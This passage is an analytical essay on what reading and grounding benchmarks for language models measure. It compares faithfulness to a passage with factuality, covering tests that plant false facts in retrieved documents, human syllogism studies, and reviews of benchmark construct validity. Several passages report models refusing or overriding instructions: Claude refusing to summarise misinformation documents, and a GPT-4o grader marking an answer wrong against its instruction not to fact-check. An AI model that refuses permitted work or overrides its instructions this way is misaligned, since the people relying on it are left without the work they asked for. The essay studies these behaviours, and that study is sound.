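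The last design is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, then replaced the correct answer in each article with a plausible wrong one. They kept the true answer in the key, so a model was marked correct only if it gave that answer instead of the article's. Claude Opus 4.6 got 74.7% right, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, got about 27%.

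In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran a similar test with news events. They told models to give the answer they believed correct if the passage contradicted what they knew. GPT-5.1 still gave the passage's planted false answer for 42.7% of events from before its training data ended and 92.0% of later ones, though such rates depend heavily on the instruction.

Without a passage, the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about later events, and they usually had no stored information to check the false account against, so I wouldn't take the 92.0% as a sign that they accept false text too readily. A model that rejected any claim not already in its memory would resist these passages, but it also couldn't use a news article to answer questions about new events.

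### Two models with the same knowledge

Imagine two models that read perfectly and know the answers to the same 80 of 100 questions. One always follows the passage. The other answers from memory when it can and uses the passage only for the remaining 20 questions. Their scores would be:

| Test | Follows the passage | Prefers memory |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 80 | 80 |
| True passages | 100 | 100 |
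| False passages, key follows the passage | 100 | 20 |
| False passages, key follows the facts | 0 | 80 |

These two models would be indistinguishable on a closed-book test or on a test with accurate passages. When the passages are false, either model can score much higher than the other, depending on which answers are marked correct.

Two real models in RAGStress come fairly close to this pattern. Without documents, Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.6%. With accurate documents, they scored 100.0% and 99.7%. With false documents, Qwen fell to 29.9%, while Opus scored the 74.7% mentioned above, close to its score from memory.

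Yang and colleagues didn't mark these answers by what the documents stated, but if they had, the ranking of Opus and Qwen would almost certainly have reversed. Opus gave wrong answers 25.3% of the time, so it could have matched the documents at most 25.3% of the time. Qwen was wrong 70.1% of the time, and would have overtaken Opus if just over 36% of its wrong answers matched the documents. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match about a third of the time, and Qwen had documents recommending one of them.

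Some of the gap between the models may have other causes, since they ran on different serving systems and another Claude model wrote the false documents. But *ClashEval* (2024) found a similar pattern in older models. Claude Opus and GPT-4o each answered from the passage about 90% of the time when only the passage was right. When only the model's memory was right, Claude Opus still answered from the passage 31% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 61% of the time.

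### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the world. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts this distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful. The remark about Japanese rule in Taiwan is also factual but unfaithful, because it adds something its source leaves out.

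Researchers don't use "grounding", "faithfulness" and "factuality" consistently. Cheng and colleagues treat grounding as a kind of factuality, and *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, lists both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Grounding under "Factuality". *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) defines "situated faithfulness" as giving the correct answer whether or not the context is correct, which is closer to what others call factuality.

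When the passage and the facts conflict, a short answer can't agree with both. Let f be the share of answers that match the passage, t the share that match the facts, and o the rest, including refusals to answer. Then

f + t + o = 1

An accuracy of 60% is the share of answers that match the passage (f) if the answer key follows the passage, or the share that match the facts (t) if the key follows the facts. The other share could be anything from zero to 40%. Publishing every share avoids this problem, as Lai and Huang do by sorting answers into false adoption, correct, abstention and other error. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a collection of altered passages, stores both the original answer and the "faithful" one, so its users can calculate f and t.

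Situated faithfulness is the average of a model's accuracy with correct contexts and its accuracy with incorrect ones, both measured against the facts. On the RAGStress figures, Opus would score about 87% and Qwen 65%. The highest score to be expected is the average of 100% and the model's accuracy from memory, which is 89% for Opus and 92% for Qwen, so Opus does nearly as well as its knowledge allows. The measure is useful to someone who wants true answers, but it would penalise a model for accurately reporting what a false document states.

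Averaging across benchmarks can also hide differences between models. Cheng and colleagues average scores for closed-book questions, grounding, image questions and web search. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar averages, 52.0% and 50.4%, but o3 scored 57.1% on the closed-book test and 36.2% on grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. The tests differ in both questions and scoring rules, so these results don't prove that the models have opposite tendencies. Still, someone choosing a model to summarise contracts should ignore the average.

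### When the passage and memory agree

When the passage is accurate, as in the item about Equatorial Guinea's capital, the score can't show whether a model read the answer or remembered it. The five models in RAGStress scored between 42.3% and 86.7% without documents, and between 98.6% and 100.0% with accurate ones. The scores with accurate documents didn't show how differently the models would respond to false ones.

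*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model answers from the passage or from memory by pairing each passage with a slightly edited version that leaves out the answer. The model should abstain when given the edited version.

Altering the facts also works, because the passage and the model's memory then lead to different answers, but it adds a conflict that most reading doesn't involve. Invented facts avoid this conflict because the model has no memory of them. For this reason, *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) uses imaginary facts as a baseline and compares them with facts that match the model's memory and facts that contradict it.

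*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of this kind, built from 100 Wikipedia introductions with 12 questions each. It replaces the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping totals and the order of events consistent. All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. The accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%.

They also replaced only some of the details, which left familiar names next to false facts. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details approached half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. This suggests that conflict between the text and a model's memory causes errors beyond those caused by unfamiliar material, so altered-fact tests may understate how well models read.

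When models answered a reasoning question about an invented document incorrectly, they gave the answer from the real version only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models rarely recall a stored answer instead of reasoning. That may be true for the invented documents, but the result is weak evidence about the real ones. Once the Apollo programme has an invented name, little in the text would prompt a model to recall Apollo. The model could have recalled answers about the real programme, but reasoned about the invented one and made ordinary mistakes.

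### Reading or obedience?

A model that answers "Germany" may have understood the altered passage but decided not to believe it. The main objection to altered-fact tests is that they may measure obedience to false text instead of reading. *FaithEval*, whose full title asks whether a model can stay faithful even if "the moon is made of marshmallows", is clearly open to this objection. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of a passage stating that wood is magnetic, which the model is supposed to treat as true when it answers.

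*FIDES* (2026) treats any drop in accuracy when a passage contradicts the model's memory as a failure of faithfulness. That is reasonable if faithfulness is the intended construct, but the drop isn't necessarily a failure of comprehension. Some altered passages are also confusing. In one by Longpre and colleagues, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. In their check, human graders picked out the expected answer in 82% of passages altered this way, compared with 91% of the originals.

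The best defence of such tests is that some jobs require a model to report false statements accurately. A summary should include a report's mistaken claims, and a clinical note should record the symptoms a patient describes even if they make no medical sense. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the documents faithfully when the claim agreed with what models believe, and 66.7% when it didn't.

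Zahraei and colleagues also accepted a faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer, so a model could pass by reporting a false claim without endorsing it. "Obedience" is therefore not quite the right word for what this test requires. Some failures were also refusals rather than reading errors. On safety-related topics such as health misinformation, Claude refused to write the summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time.

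I think reporting a text accurately and believing it are different enough that a test should specify which one it requires. For the altered war passage, rewording the question would remove much of the ambiguity: "According to the passage, whom did the United States fight?" "Taiwan" is then both faithful and factual, since the passage does name Taiwan. A model that still answers "Germany" has misread either the passage or the question.

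## Do instructions settle which knowledge may be used?

Adding "According to the passage" to a question specifies which source a model should use. A school or company still needs the construct statement to know what the resulting score is evidence of. The instruction and the construct statement can conflict, and even a careful instruction may not change what people or models do.

### Four combinations of instruction and construct

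In the item about Equatorial Guinea's capital, the dispute is over the use of recall. The instruction can allow or forbid recall, whether or not the construct includes it.

| | Construct includes recall | Construct excludes recall |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction allows recall | Answering from memory is within the rules, and the score means what it should | Answering from memory is within the rules, but the score misleads |
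| Instruction forbids recall | Answering from memory breaks the rules, but is evidence of the construct | Answering from memory breaks the rules, and the score misleads |

Suppose a publisher tells pupils they may use anything they know, then sells the scores as a measure of reading. A pupil who ticks Ciudad de la Paz from memory has followed the instructions, but a teacher who treats the score as a sign of reading ability will be misled. The publisher has to change either the items or the claim that the scores measure reading.

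If pupils are told to use only the passage, one who answers from outside knowledge breaks the rule, but a correct answer still earns the same mark. The instruction makes the score a better measure only if pupils obey it or the marking can catch those who don't. Grounding benchmarks try to catch violations by rejecting claims that the document doesn't support, even true ones.

An instruction can also forbid something that the construct includes. Suppose a company tells a model to use only the supplied documents, then advertises the score as a measure of how much the model knows. A model that follows the instruction loses marks whenever the documents leave out a fact the model could have recalled, so the score understates its knowledge. Comparing it with a model that ignores the instruction is unfair, because the second model's score is more accurate.

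Many instructions don't mention recall. Test-takers then have to guess what the tester wants, and people who have taken a lot of tests are better at guessing.

### People who answered from experience

In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria describes presenting villagers in Central Asia in the early 1930s with syllogisms, arguments in which two premises lead to a conclusion. In one, the premises were that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and the question was what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager replied that there are different sorts of bears. The experimenter repeated the premises and asked what they implied, but the villager still wouldn't answer, saying, "We always speak only of what we see."

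By then the instruction was explicit, and a young Uzbek who was listening followed it easily. The villager added that an old man who had seen a white bear could be believed. Relying on witnesses is a sensible way to treat claims about distant places, and the remark suggests that the villager was declining to vouch for a fact rather than failing to see what followed from the premises.

Luria concluded that people without schooling hadn't acquired the syllogism as a tool for inference. Some of the evidence is hard to explain as caution. When villagers had to repeat a problem about precious metals and gold, some turned the premises into questions, and one reversed the premise that precious metals don't rust. But villagers reasoned well about matters of direct concern to them, and after long discussion, some agreed that "from your words" cotton couldn't grow in cold, damp England. People with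 some education answered at once, but school teaches the conventions of such questions as well as the logic.

*Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research* (Scribner, 1976) describes an attempt to rule out misunderstanding. In earlier research, Kpelle villagers in West Africa had done no better than chance on syllogisms, while Kpelle high school students did about as well as American students. One problem stated that all stores in Kpelleland are in a town and that Mr. Ukatu has a store in Kpelleland, and asked whether the store is in a town. Scribner worked with expert translators on instructions explaining that the problems were hypothetical. The villagers then went through practice problems showing that the premises alone determined the answer.

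At the end, Scribner asked each person to make up a similar problem. A village tailor offered this one: your son is up a palm tree cutting nuts while you cook, and you hear a sound. How can you find out whether a nut fell or your son did?

The tailor had understood that the task involved reasoning, not factual knowledge. But the problem has several good answers, such as going to look or listening for another sound. It resembles the Kpelle riddles in which the person who argues most persuasively for an answer wins. Villagers who took the syllogisms for riddles may have thought that a clever reason mattered more than choosing yes or no. Scribner concluded that the instructions covered everything they needed to but still failed to communicate what kind of problem it was.

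Scribner also recounts an experiment by Glick, who asked Kpelle rice farmers to group objects that belonged together. Most grouped them by use or appearance instead of by category, and many said this was the clever way to do it. Glick then asked a farmer to group the objects as a stupid person might, and the farmer sorted them perfectly by category. Glick was following up a hunch, not running a controlled study, but the result shows that at least one farmer had an ability the original test seemed to show was missing.

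Setting a problem in a place nobody could have visited may also make the rules clearer. According to *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, young children with little or no schooling reason competently if someone prompts them to imagine that the premises are about a distant planet. Adults with little or no schooling relied on experience when given only a minimal prompt.

Henle (1962) gives the general version of this defence in *On the relation between logic and thinking*. People who judge whether a conclusion is true, instead of whether it follows, haven't accepted the logical task, so their answers don't necessarily show that they reason badly. But one could excuse any mistake this way, so we need separate evidence, such as the tailor's riddle or the farmer's second grouping, that someone was doing a different task.

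### How much difference does the wording make?

Educated people make a similar mistake, called belief bias, when they accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. For example, they might accept the argument that all flowers fade and all roses fade, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that curtains, which also fade, are flowers. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) found that belief bias was stronger for invalid arguments than for valid ones.

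In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues later tried long instructions that explained how logic works and what it means for a conclusion to be necessary. *Debiasing by instruction* (1994) then attempted to replicate the result. The figures below show the share of people who accepted an argument with a believable conclusion. They are restated from a comparison in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* by Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019).

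| Study | Accepted valid arguments | Accepted invalid arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, ordinary instructions | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| Newstead and colleagues, long instructions | 75% | 17% | 58 points |
| *Debiasing by instruction*, same long instructions | 81% | 44% | 37 points |

With ordinary instructions, people accepted the invalid arguments as often as the valid ones. The long instructions told them to reject a conclusion unless they were "absolutely sure" of it, and Macchi and colleagues suspect this made people more inclined to reject everything. That may explain why they accepted fewer valid arguments. But acceptance of the invalid ones fell much further, so people also seem to have become better at telling the two apart.

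The table probably overstates what the instructions achieved, though. Newstead and colleagues' control group rejected 50% of the invalid arguments without them, compared with 8% in 1983, so the samples or the problems must have differed. *Debiasing by instruction* found in two of its three experiments that belief still had an effect even when the instructions emphasised logical necessity. Oddly, the third experiment used elaborate instructions that left out necessity, and these reduced the effect. The paper concludes that instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

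Macchi and colleagues had more success by adding a single word, "necessarily", to the question. When they asked students whether the conclusion about roses followed from the premises, only 4% of those without training in logic and 10% of those who had taken a logic course correctly said no. When they asked other students whether it "necessarily" followed, 66% and 77% said no. They argue that most people had misread the original question, which is plausible, since the logic students had studied this distinction.

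But they tried the new wording only on the invalid argument. If "necessarily" also makes people reject valid arguments, some of the improvement doesn't come from better reasoning. Macchi and colleagues raise the same objection to the long instructions.

Long instructions also affect what the score means. An explanation of logical necessity is a short lesson, so the results of people who have just read one show what they can do after being taught, which may differ from how they usually reason.

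### One conflict under five instructions

*Task Matters*, by Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze, tests whether language models can switch between sources of knowledge when instructed to. It keeps the facts the same and varies the instruction.

The researchers started with roughly 13,700 questions that have more than one acceptable answer. To find out what a model believed, they showed it each answer separately and asked whether it was correct, wording the request in several ways. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. Models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests, and the researchers acknowledge that this filter only reduces that problem. The filter also leaves each model with a different set of questions, from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

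They then paired each question with three main kinds of passage:

- **Agreeing.** A source text that supports the model's answer.
- **Plausible conflict.** A real source text that supports a rival answer.
- **Implausible conflict.** A version rewritten by GPT-4o to support an answer that is hard to believe.

In the example given to GPT-4o, one source dates the US Navy's adoption of the Whitehead torpedo to 1892 and another dates it to 1894. The rewritten passage dates it to 1752, with a design bought from the French. The plausible passages therefore aren't known to be false, and some may be more accurate than what the model learned in training.

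The five tasks differ in what the model has to do with the passage:

| Task | Instruction | Expected answer when sources conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-free | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence in the passage |
| Contextual knowledge | Use only the passage | The passage's answer |
| Parametric knowledge | Ignore the passage and use your own belief | The answer the model gave earlier |
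| Combined knowledge | Combine your knowledge with a source that may be unreliable | Both answers |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Reflect two passages that disagree | Both answers |

When GPT-5.2 was told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its own belief. When it was told to use only its own belief, it scored 89.2% with agreeing passages, 33.7% with plausible conflicts and 71.8% with implausible ones. So under both instructions, it often failed to rely only on the source it was told to use. Conflict made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence.

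*Task Matters* describes the 31-point gap as the largest of any model, but its full results show a larger gap for Qwen2.5-14B, from 87.4% to 41.6%. Those results also show that the same change can raise a model's score under one instruction and lower it under another. When the researchers added an explanation to the plausible passages, Qwen's score rose from 70.2% to 85.5% on the passage-only task and fell from 25.7% to 4.1% on the memory-only task.

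The researchers tested whether firmer instructions would help, but only on two small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. They used three wordings, ranging from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The firmest wording raised Mistral's average score slightly, from 45.7 to 49.5, and lowered OLMo's from 45.2 to 30.8.

On the memory-only task, plausible conflicts lowered Mistral's score by about 30 points under every wording, so firmer instructions didn't solve the problem. On the passage-only task, the check is harder to reconcile with the main experiment. There, Mistral dropped from 65.3% with agreeing passages to 28.5% with plausible conflicts, but in the check it did better with the conflicting passages under all three wordings. The paper describes the patterns as consistent, but that is true only of the memory-only task. We also can't infer from a check on two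 small models how GPT-5.2 would respond to a firmer instruction.

Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. One question asks for the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. According to one passage, a significant number of residents have fishing-related jobs, while according to the other, many work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. Both can be true, and neither passage states which occupation is most common. The passage-only prompt forbids assumptions beyond the text, so a very careful reader might reject every option.

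The prompt for the combined task includes an instruction to answer based on the model's "best possible knowledge" and a warning that the source isn't always reliable. A model that relies more on its memory than on the passage could reasonably give one answer, but the key requires two. When the conflicts were plausible, the five smaller models gave exactly the expected pair at most about 2% of the time. These low scores may reflect the prompt more than the models' ability to combine sources.

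### One false sentence, two correct answers

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used a simpler conflict. Each of 100 questions came with a document containing a single false sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter directed an obscure film that Gus Trikonis actually directed. The first prompt was an instruction to use only the document and no prior knowledge. The second was an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and not the document, which might contain errors. The answer "David Nutter" is therefore correct under the first prompt and wrong under the second.

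| Model | Followed the document when told to use only the document | Followed the document when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

These percentages appear to leave out answers that matched neither name. A separate breakdown implies that, when told to use their own knowledge, Claude followed the document on 5 of the 100 questions and Gemini on 6. Those counts fit the table only if about 34 of Claude's answers and 49 of Gemini's matched neither name. So the models rarely repeated the false name, but they didn't always give the right one.

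The models may often have lacked the knowledge to answer. Without any document, DeepSeek correctly answered 39.6% of a larger set of 450 such questions, and GPT-5.5 answered 62.0%. When told to use its own knowledge, DeepSeek followed the document on 76.5% of the questions about the least-known subjects and 39.4% of those about the best-known. Some of its apparent failure to follow the instruction could therefore be due to a lack of knowledge, although a model can respond that it doesn't know the answer.

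The memory-only prompt told the models to answer from memory, but it also warned them that the document might be wrong. Without the warning, the models might have followed the document more often.

The perfect scores for using only the document contrast with GPT-5.2's 31-point loss in *Task Matters*. A sentence that names a director leaves little to interpret, whereas *Task Matters* used passages that GPT-4o had deliberately made implausible. The models also differed, so neither result shows how often models in general obey such instructions.

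The rest of the conversation can also affect which source a model uses. When given the false sentence and no instruction about sources, Claude followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then said that a new source disagreed, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. A prompt can therefore change a model's answers without forbidding anything, much as telling GPT-5.1 to guess lowered its scores on questions with missing images.

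### What does a failure measure?

GPT-5.2's 33.7% on the memory-only task could mean that it can't set aside what it has just read. It had a settled answer to each question, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the result. If it could ignore the passage, the passage's plausibility shouldn't affect its score, but it scored 38 points higher when the passage was implausible. People with belief bias seem to have similar difficulty ignoring a believable conclusion.

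Or the model may have misread the instruction. The prompt asked for its "own belief", and someone who has just read a good source for 1894 may now sincerely believe 1894. This explanation is weaker because the prompt also told the model to ignore everything it was given. Asking "What would you have answered before reading this?" would remove the ambiguity. Testers could also use Scribner's method and ask the model to write a similar item with its answer key, which would show whether it had understood which source the answer should come from.

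A model may fail the passage-only task because it avoids repeating false statements, even if it can interpret both the passage and the instruction. Qwen2.5-14B copied the relevant sentence as accurately from implausible passages as from passages that agreed with world knowledge, so it could evidently find the answer it so often failed to choose.

*Task Matters* includes a clearer case, in which GPT-4o graded another model's answers. The prompt told it not to fact-check and to assume that the reference answer was correct. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The other model also answered yes, repeating the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous.

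GPT-4o had plainly interpreted the response correctly, but its reluctance was a failure because the task was to compare two answers. The same reluctance would be welcome in an assistant talking to someone with a toothache. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

How much these explanations matter depends on the construct. If a company wants to know whether a model will follow its instructions, the model fails whether it misunderstands them or understands them and doesn't comply. If the score is supposed to measure reading, a model that understood the passage but didn't believe it should get credit.

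Two questions about the same passage can separate some of these cases: when did the navy adopt the torpedo according to the passage, and when did it actually adopt it? Suppose a model would answer "1892" without the passage. If it answers "1752" and then "1892", it has read the implausible passage and rejected it. If it answers "1752" twice, it has probably accepted the passage, and if it answers "1892" twice, it has failed to report what the passage states.

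## How clearly do benchmarks say what they measure?

A construct statement is useful only if benchmark developers write one and make it clear. The review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues is the largest study of how often they do so. Its main figures are widely cited but less reliable than they appear.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that didn't introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522, and 29 experts accepted 445 of those. The researchers also sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand, and the model had wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged.

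One expert then filled in a long questionnaire about each paper. The results that bear most on construct statements are:

- 78.2% of the papers define what the benchmark measures.
- 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning that the term has many rival definitions or no clear one.
- 53.4% of the papers offer some evidence that the benchmark is valid.

Together, the first two figures imply that only about 41% of the papers give a widely accepted definition.

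To check the coding, two experts independently answered the questionnaire for a sample of 46 papers. They agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper defined what it measured. Random answers would match 50% of the time if yes and no were equally likely, and about 66% of the time if each expert said yes to 78% of papers (0.78² + 0.22²). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.07 on this question, 0.32 on whether the definition was contested and 0.31 on evidence of validity. It averaged 0.52 over all the questions.

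The 78.2% may therefore reflect how readily the experts said yes more than what the papers contain. Their disagreement still suggests that many papers did not define their constructs plainly, since experts in the field should otherwise have been able to agree on which ones did. The questionnaire may have contributed to the disagreement, because the experts had to judge whether the construct was "explicitly defined" and decide for themselves how much detail a definition needs.

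*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review in arguing that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence for it. These figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because a test can be valid even if its authors never defended its validity. Bean and colleagues themselves examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and judged it generally valid for that kind of maths despite several omissions.

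The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only 14 of the 2,189 papers date from 2018 or 2019. Most of the older reading and inference tests that researchers have argued about are therefore missing. The reviewers didn't count disputes about shortcuts either, so the review can't show whether vaguer benchmarks cause more of them.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 46 practitioners, who rated eight language tasks, such as translation and question answering, on how clearly the field defines each task and how good its benchmarks are. Tasks rated as clearer tended to have better-rated benchmarks, but the link was weak. For example, respondents thought translation was fairly well defined but rated its scoring methods poorly. The same people also gave both ratings, so one may have influenced the other.

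Subramonian and colleagues explain such results by separating two kinds of disagreement. People may disagree about what the task is, including which methods of doing it are acceptable, or they may agree about the task but think a benchmark measures it badly. A better statement of the construct can directly help only with the first kind.

### Missing statements and broad ones

BoolQ has 15,942 yes/no questions that people really asked, each with a relevant paragraph. Other benchmarks have reused it for different purposes. For example, HELM, a large collection of tests from 2022, uses it to measure accuracy, social bias and other qualities.

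HELM effectively doesn't say what its accuracy scores measure. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that HELM describes "accuracy" as an umbrella term for accuracy-like metrics, which names the score without explaining what it is evidence of. Liu and colleagues also found no explanation of why BoolQ should reveal social bias, and HELM leaves users to decide how to interpret the results. Without an explanation of what a yes-or-no answer about an ordinary topic shows about bias, nobody can tell whether a model reached that answer by a shortcut.

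More often, a paper does say what its benchmark measures, but names a very broad ability. The GSM8K paper describes the benchmark as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", and attributes its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how informative such labels are by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two "reasoning" benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark did. Some general ability may drive all of these scores, and the analysis didn't correct for it. Even so, a reader can learn little from the label "reasoning" about how a benchmark differs from a test of knowledge.

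A broad label can also support two fair readings that treat the same cue in opposite ways. The conclusion of *BoolQ* (2019) calls it a "reading comprehension dataset of naturally occurring yes/no questions". Suppose an item asks whether penguins can fly and supplies a paragraph about penguins, and a model answers "no" from memory:

- If the important words are "reading comprehension", the score should show that the model understood the paragraph, so recall is a shortcut.
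- If the important words are "naturally occurring", the score should show how well the model answers questions that people really have. Recall is then legitimate, because the person who asked wanted to know about penguins.

The second reading is plausible. The same conclusion suggests a future version that would correspond better to an "end-user application". The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) also describes BoolQ as mainly a reading test that researchers can use for question answering, reasoning and inference.

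SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of eight datasets, includes BoolQ as part of a test of general language understanding. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object that SuperGLUE and its predecessor, GLUE, treat language skill and world knowledge as one thing. They argue that skill in English carries over from one text to another, whereas world knowledge has no natural limit. Knowledge of penguins would distort the results of a test of language skill, but it would be part of what a test of world knowledge is meant to measure.

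Raji and colleagues think no finite dataset can measure such general abilities. They also criticise how GLUE's creators chose its tasks. The creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. This is a sensible way to assemble a competition, but we can't infer from tasks chosen this way what the creators meant by language understanding, so the tasks can't make up for a vague statement of what the benchmark measures.

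### Statements that conflict with the items, or with later claims

A benchmark's items may not match its label, even when the label is clear. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. In one example item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype about men, or it may just reason badly about what the text supports.

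Desai and colleagues found that the average correlation between models' rankings on BBQ accuracy and their rankings on reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than the correlation with their rankings on other bias benchmarks. Part of that difference may arise because bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another. But the gym item also suggests that BBQ accuracy partly reflects reasoning. A model can earn marks by reasoning carefully whether or not it is biased, so that skill is irrelevant to a test of bias, though it is what a test of reasoning should measure. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

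In DecodingTrust-Fair, another benchmark with a bias label, models predict from a list of attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The benchmark penalises differences in the predictions for different races and sexes. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score. Using that knowledge would be a legitimate way to make accurate predictions, but here it can be scored as prejudice. The first entailment challenge had a similar conflict between a definition and its answer key, which labelled the BSE and "Smells Like Teen Spirit" examples inconsistently.

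In other cases, a benchmark's creators describe reasonably what it measures, but someone later uses the score to support a different claim. SuperGLUE's creators presented it as an evaluation of language understanding. Microsoft's DeBERTa model later passed the human score, which Microsoft called "an important milestone toward general AI" in January 2021. World knowledge might have contributed to DeBERTa's score. SuperGLUE's creators were happy to reward such knowledge, but it would not show much about general AI.

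Benchmark authors seem to overclaim less often than users do. The experts in the review by Bean and colleagues judged that authors' claims fitted their own definitions in 435 cases and not in 18, and the experts agreed well on this question. The result is only partly reassuring, because almost any claim fits a broad enough definition.

### Saying what does not count

The simplest remedy that Bean and colleagues recommend for contested terms is to state what the construct excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. BoolQ could have stated that its score shows how well a model understands a paragraph, and that an answer the model could have given without the paragraph is not evidence of this. That would settle the penguin item, at least for anyone who accepts the statement.

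Models can still score points by using a cue that the benchmark's authors have declared unacceptable, so the authors would also have to report how models score without the paragraphs, or drop the items that models can answer without them. Authors can exclude only the cues they have thought of, so Subramonian and colleagues suggest that they describe how other people might dispute their lists of acceptable and unacceptable methods.

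A safety benchmark that measures only whether models refuse harmful requests gives full marks to a model that refuses everything. Researchers didn't want to count such excessive caution as safety, so they built over-refusal benchmarks to measure it. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to have lower over-refusal scores, so the two kinds of benchmark clearly measure different things. Their "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks did not show such a clear difference.

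### Evidence-centred design

Liu and colleagues adapted a more thorough method, evidence-centred design, from educational testing. It treats a test as a way of gathering evidence about an ability. Benchmark authors first state who or what will take the test, who will use the results and how. They then work through five parts of the design, and for each they describe their choice, justify it, and give evidence for that justification. Liu and colleagues filled in the method's 20-question worksheet for BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, using the papers that introduced those benchmarks.

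| Part of the design | What the authors must explain | A gap that Liu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which ability the test measures, and why its users need to know | SuperGLUE's paper doesn't define components such as "causal reasoning" |
| Content | How the items bring out that ability | HELM's paper doesn't justify using BoolQ to measure bias |
| Adaptation | How testers train or instruct the model | The BoolQ and SuperGLUE papers don't specify this |
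| Assembly | Which items go into the test | HELM's paper doesn't explain how its creators chose up to 1,000 items per dataset |
| Evidence | How answers become a score | The papers mostly defend their metrics as standard practice |

The gap in adaptation affects whether a model can learn shortcuts. One BoolQ user might train a model on thousands of its examples, while another just asks a general-purpose model the questions. The first model has a chance to learn patterns peculiar to BoolQ, such as which kinds of question usually have the answer "yes", while the second has less chance unless its training data included BoolQ. Whether a score depends on such patterns is therefore partly up to the user, so the BoolQ paper can't establish it in advance.

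Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the work can be slow and expensive, and that people may treat the worksheet as a list of boxes to tick. Requiring evidence is the best protection against box-ticking, because a plausible justification is much easier to write than to test.

### A validity argument for BoolQ

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, start from the conclusion that someone wants to draw and work back to what it needs. Their approach follows Kane's, and they summarise it as

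M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions and I is the inference. Scores alone rarely imply anything interesting, so the work lies in A. The procedure has four steps: define the inference, specify the conditions that would make it valid, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and constrain the inference to what the evidence supports.

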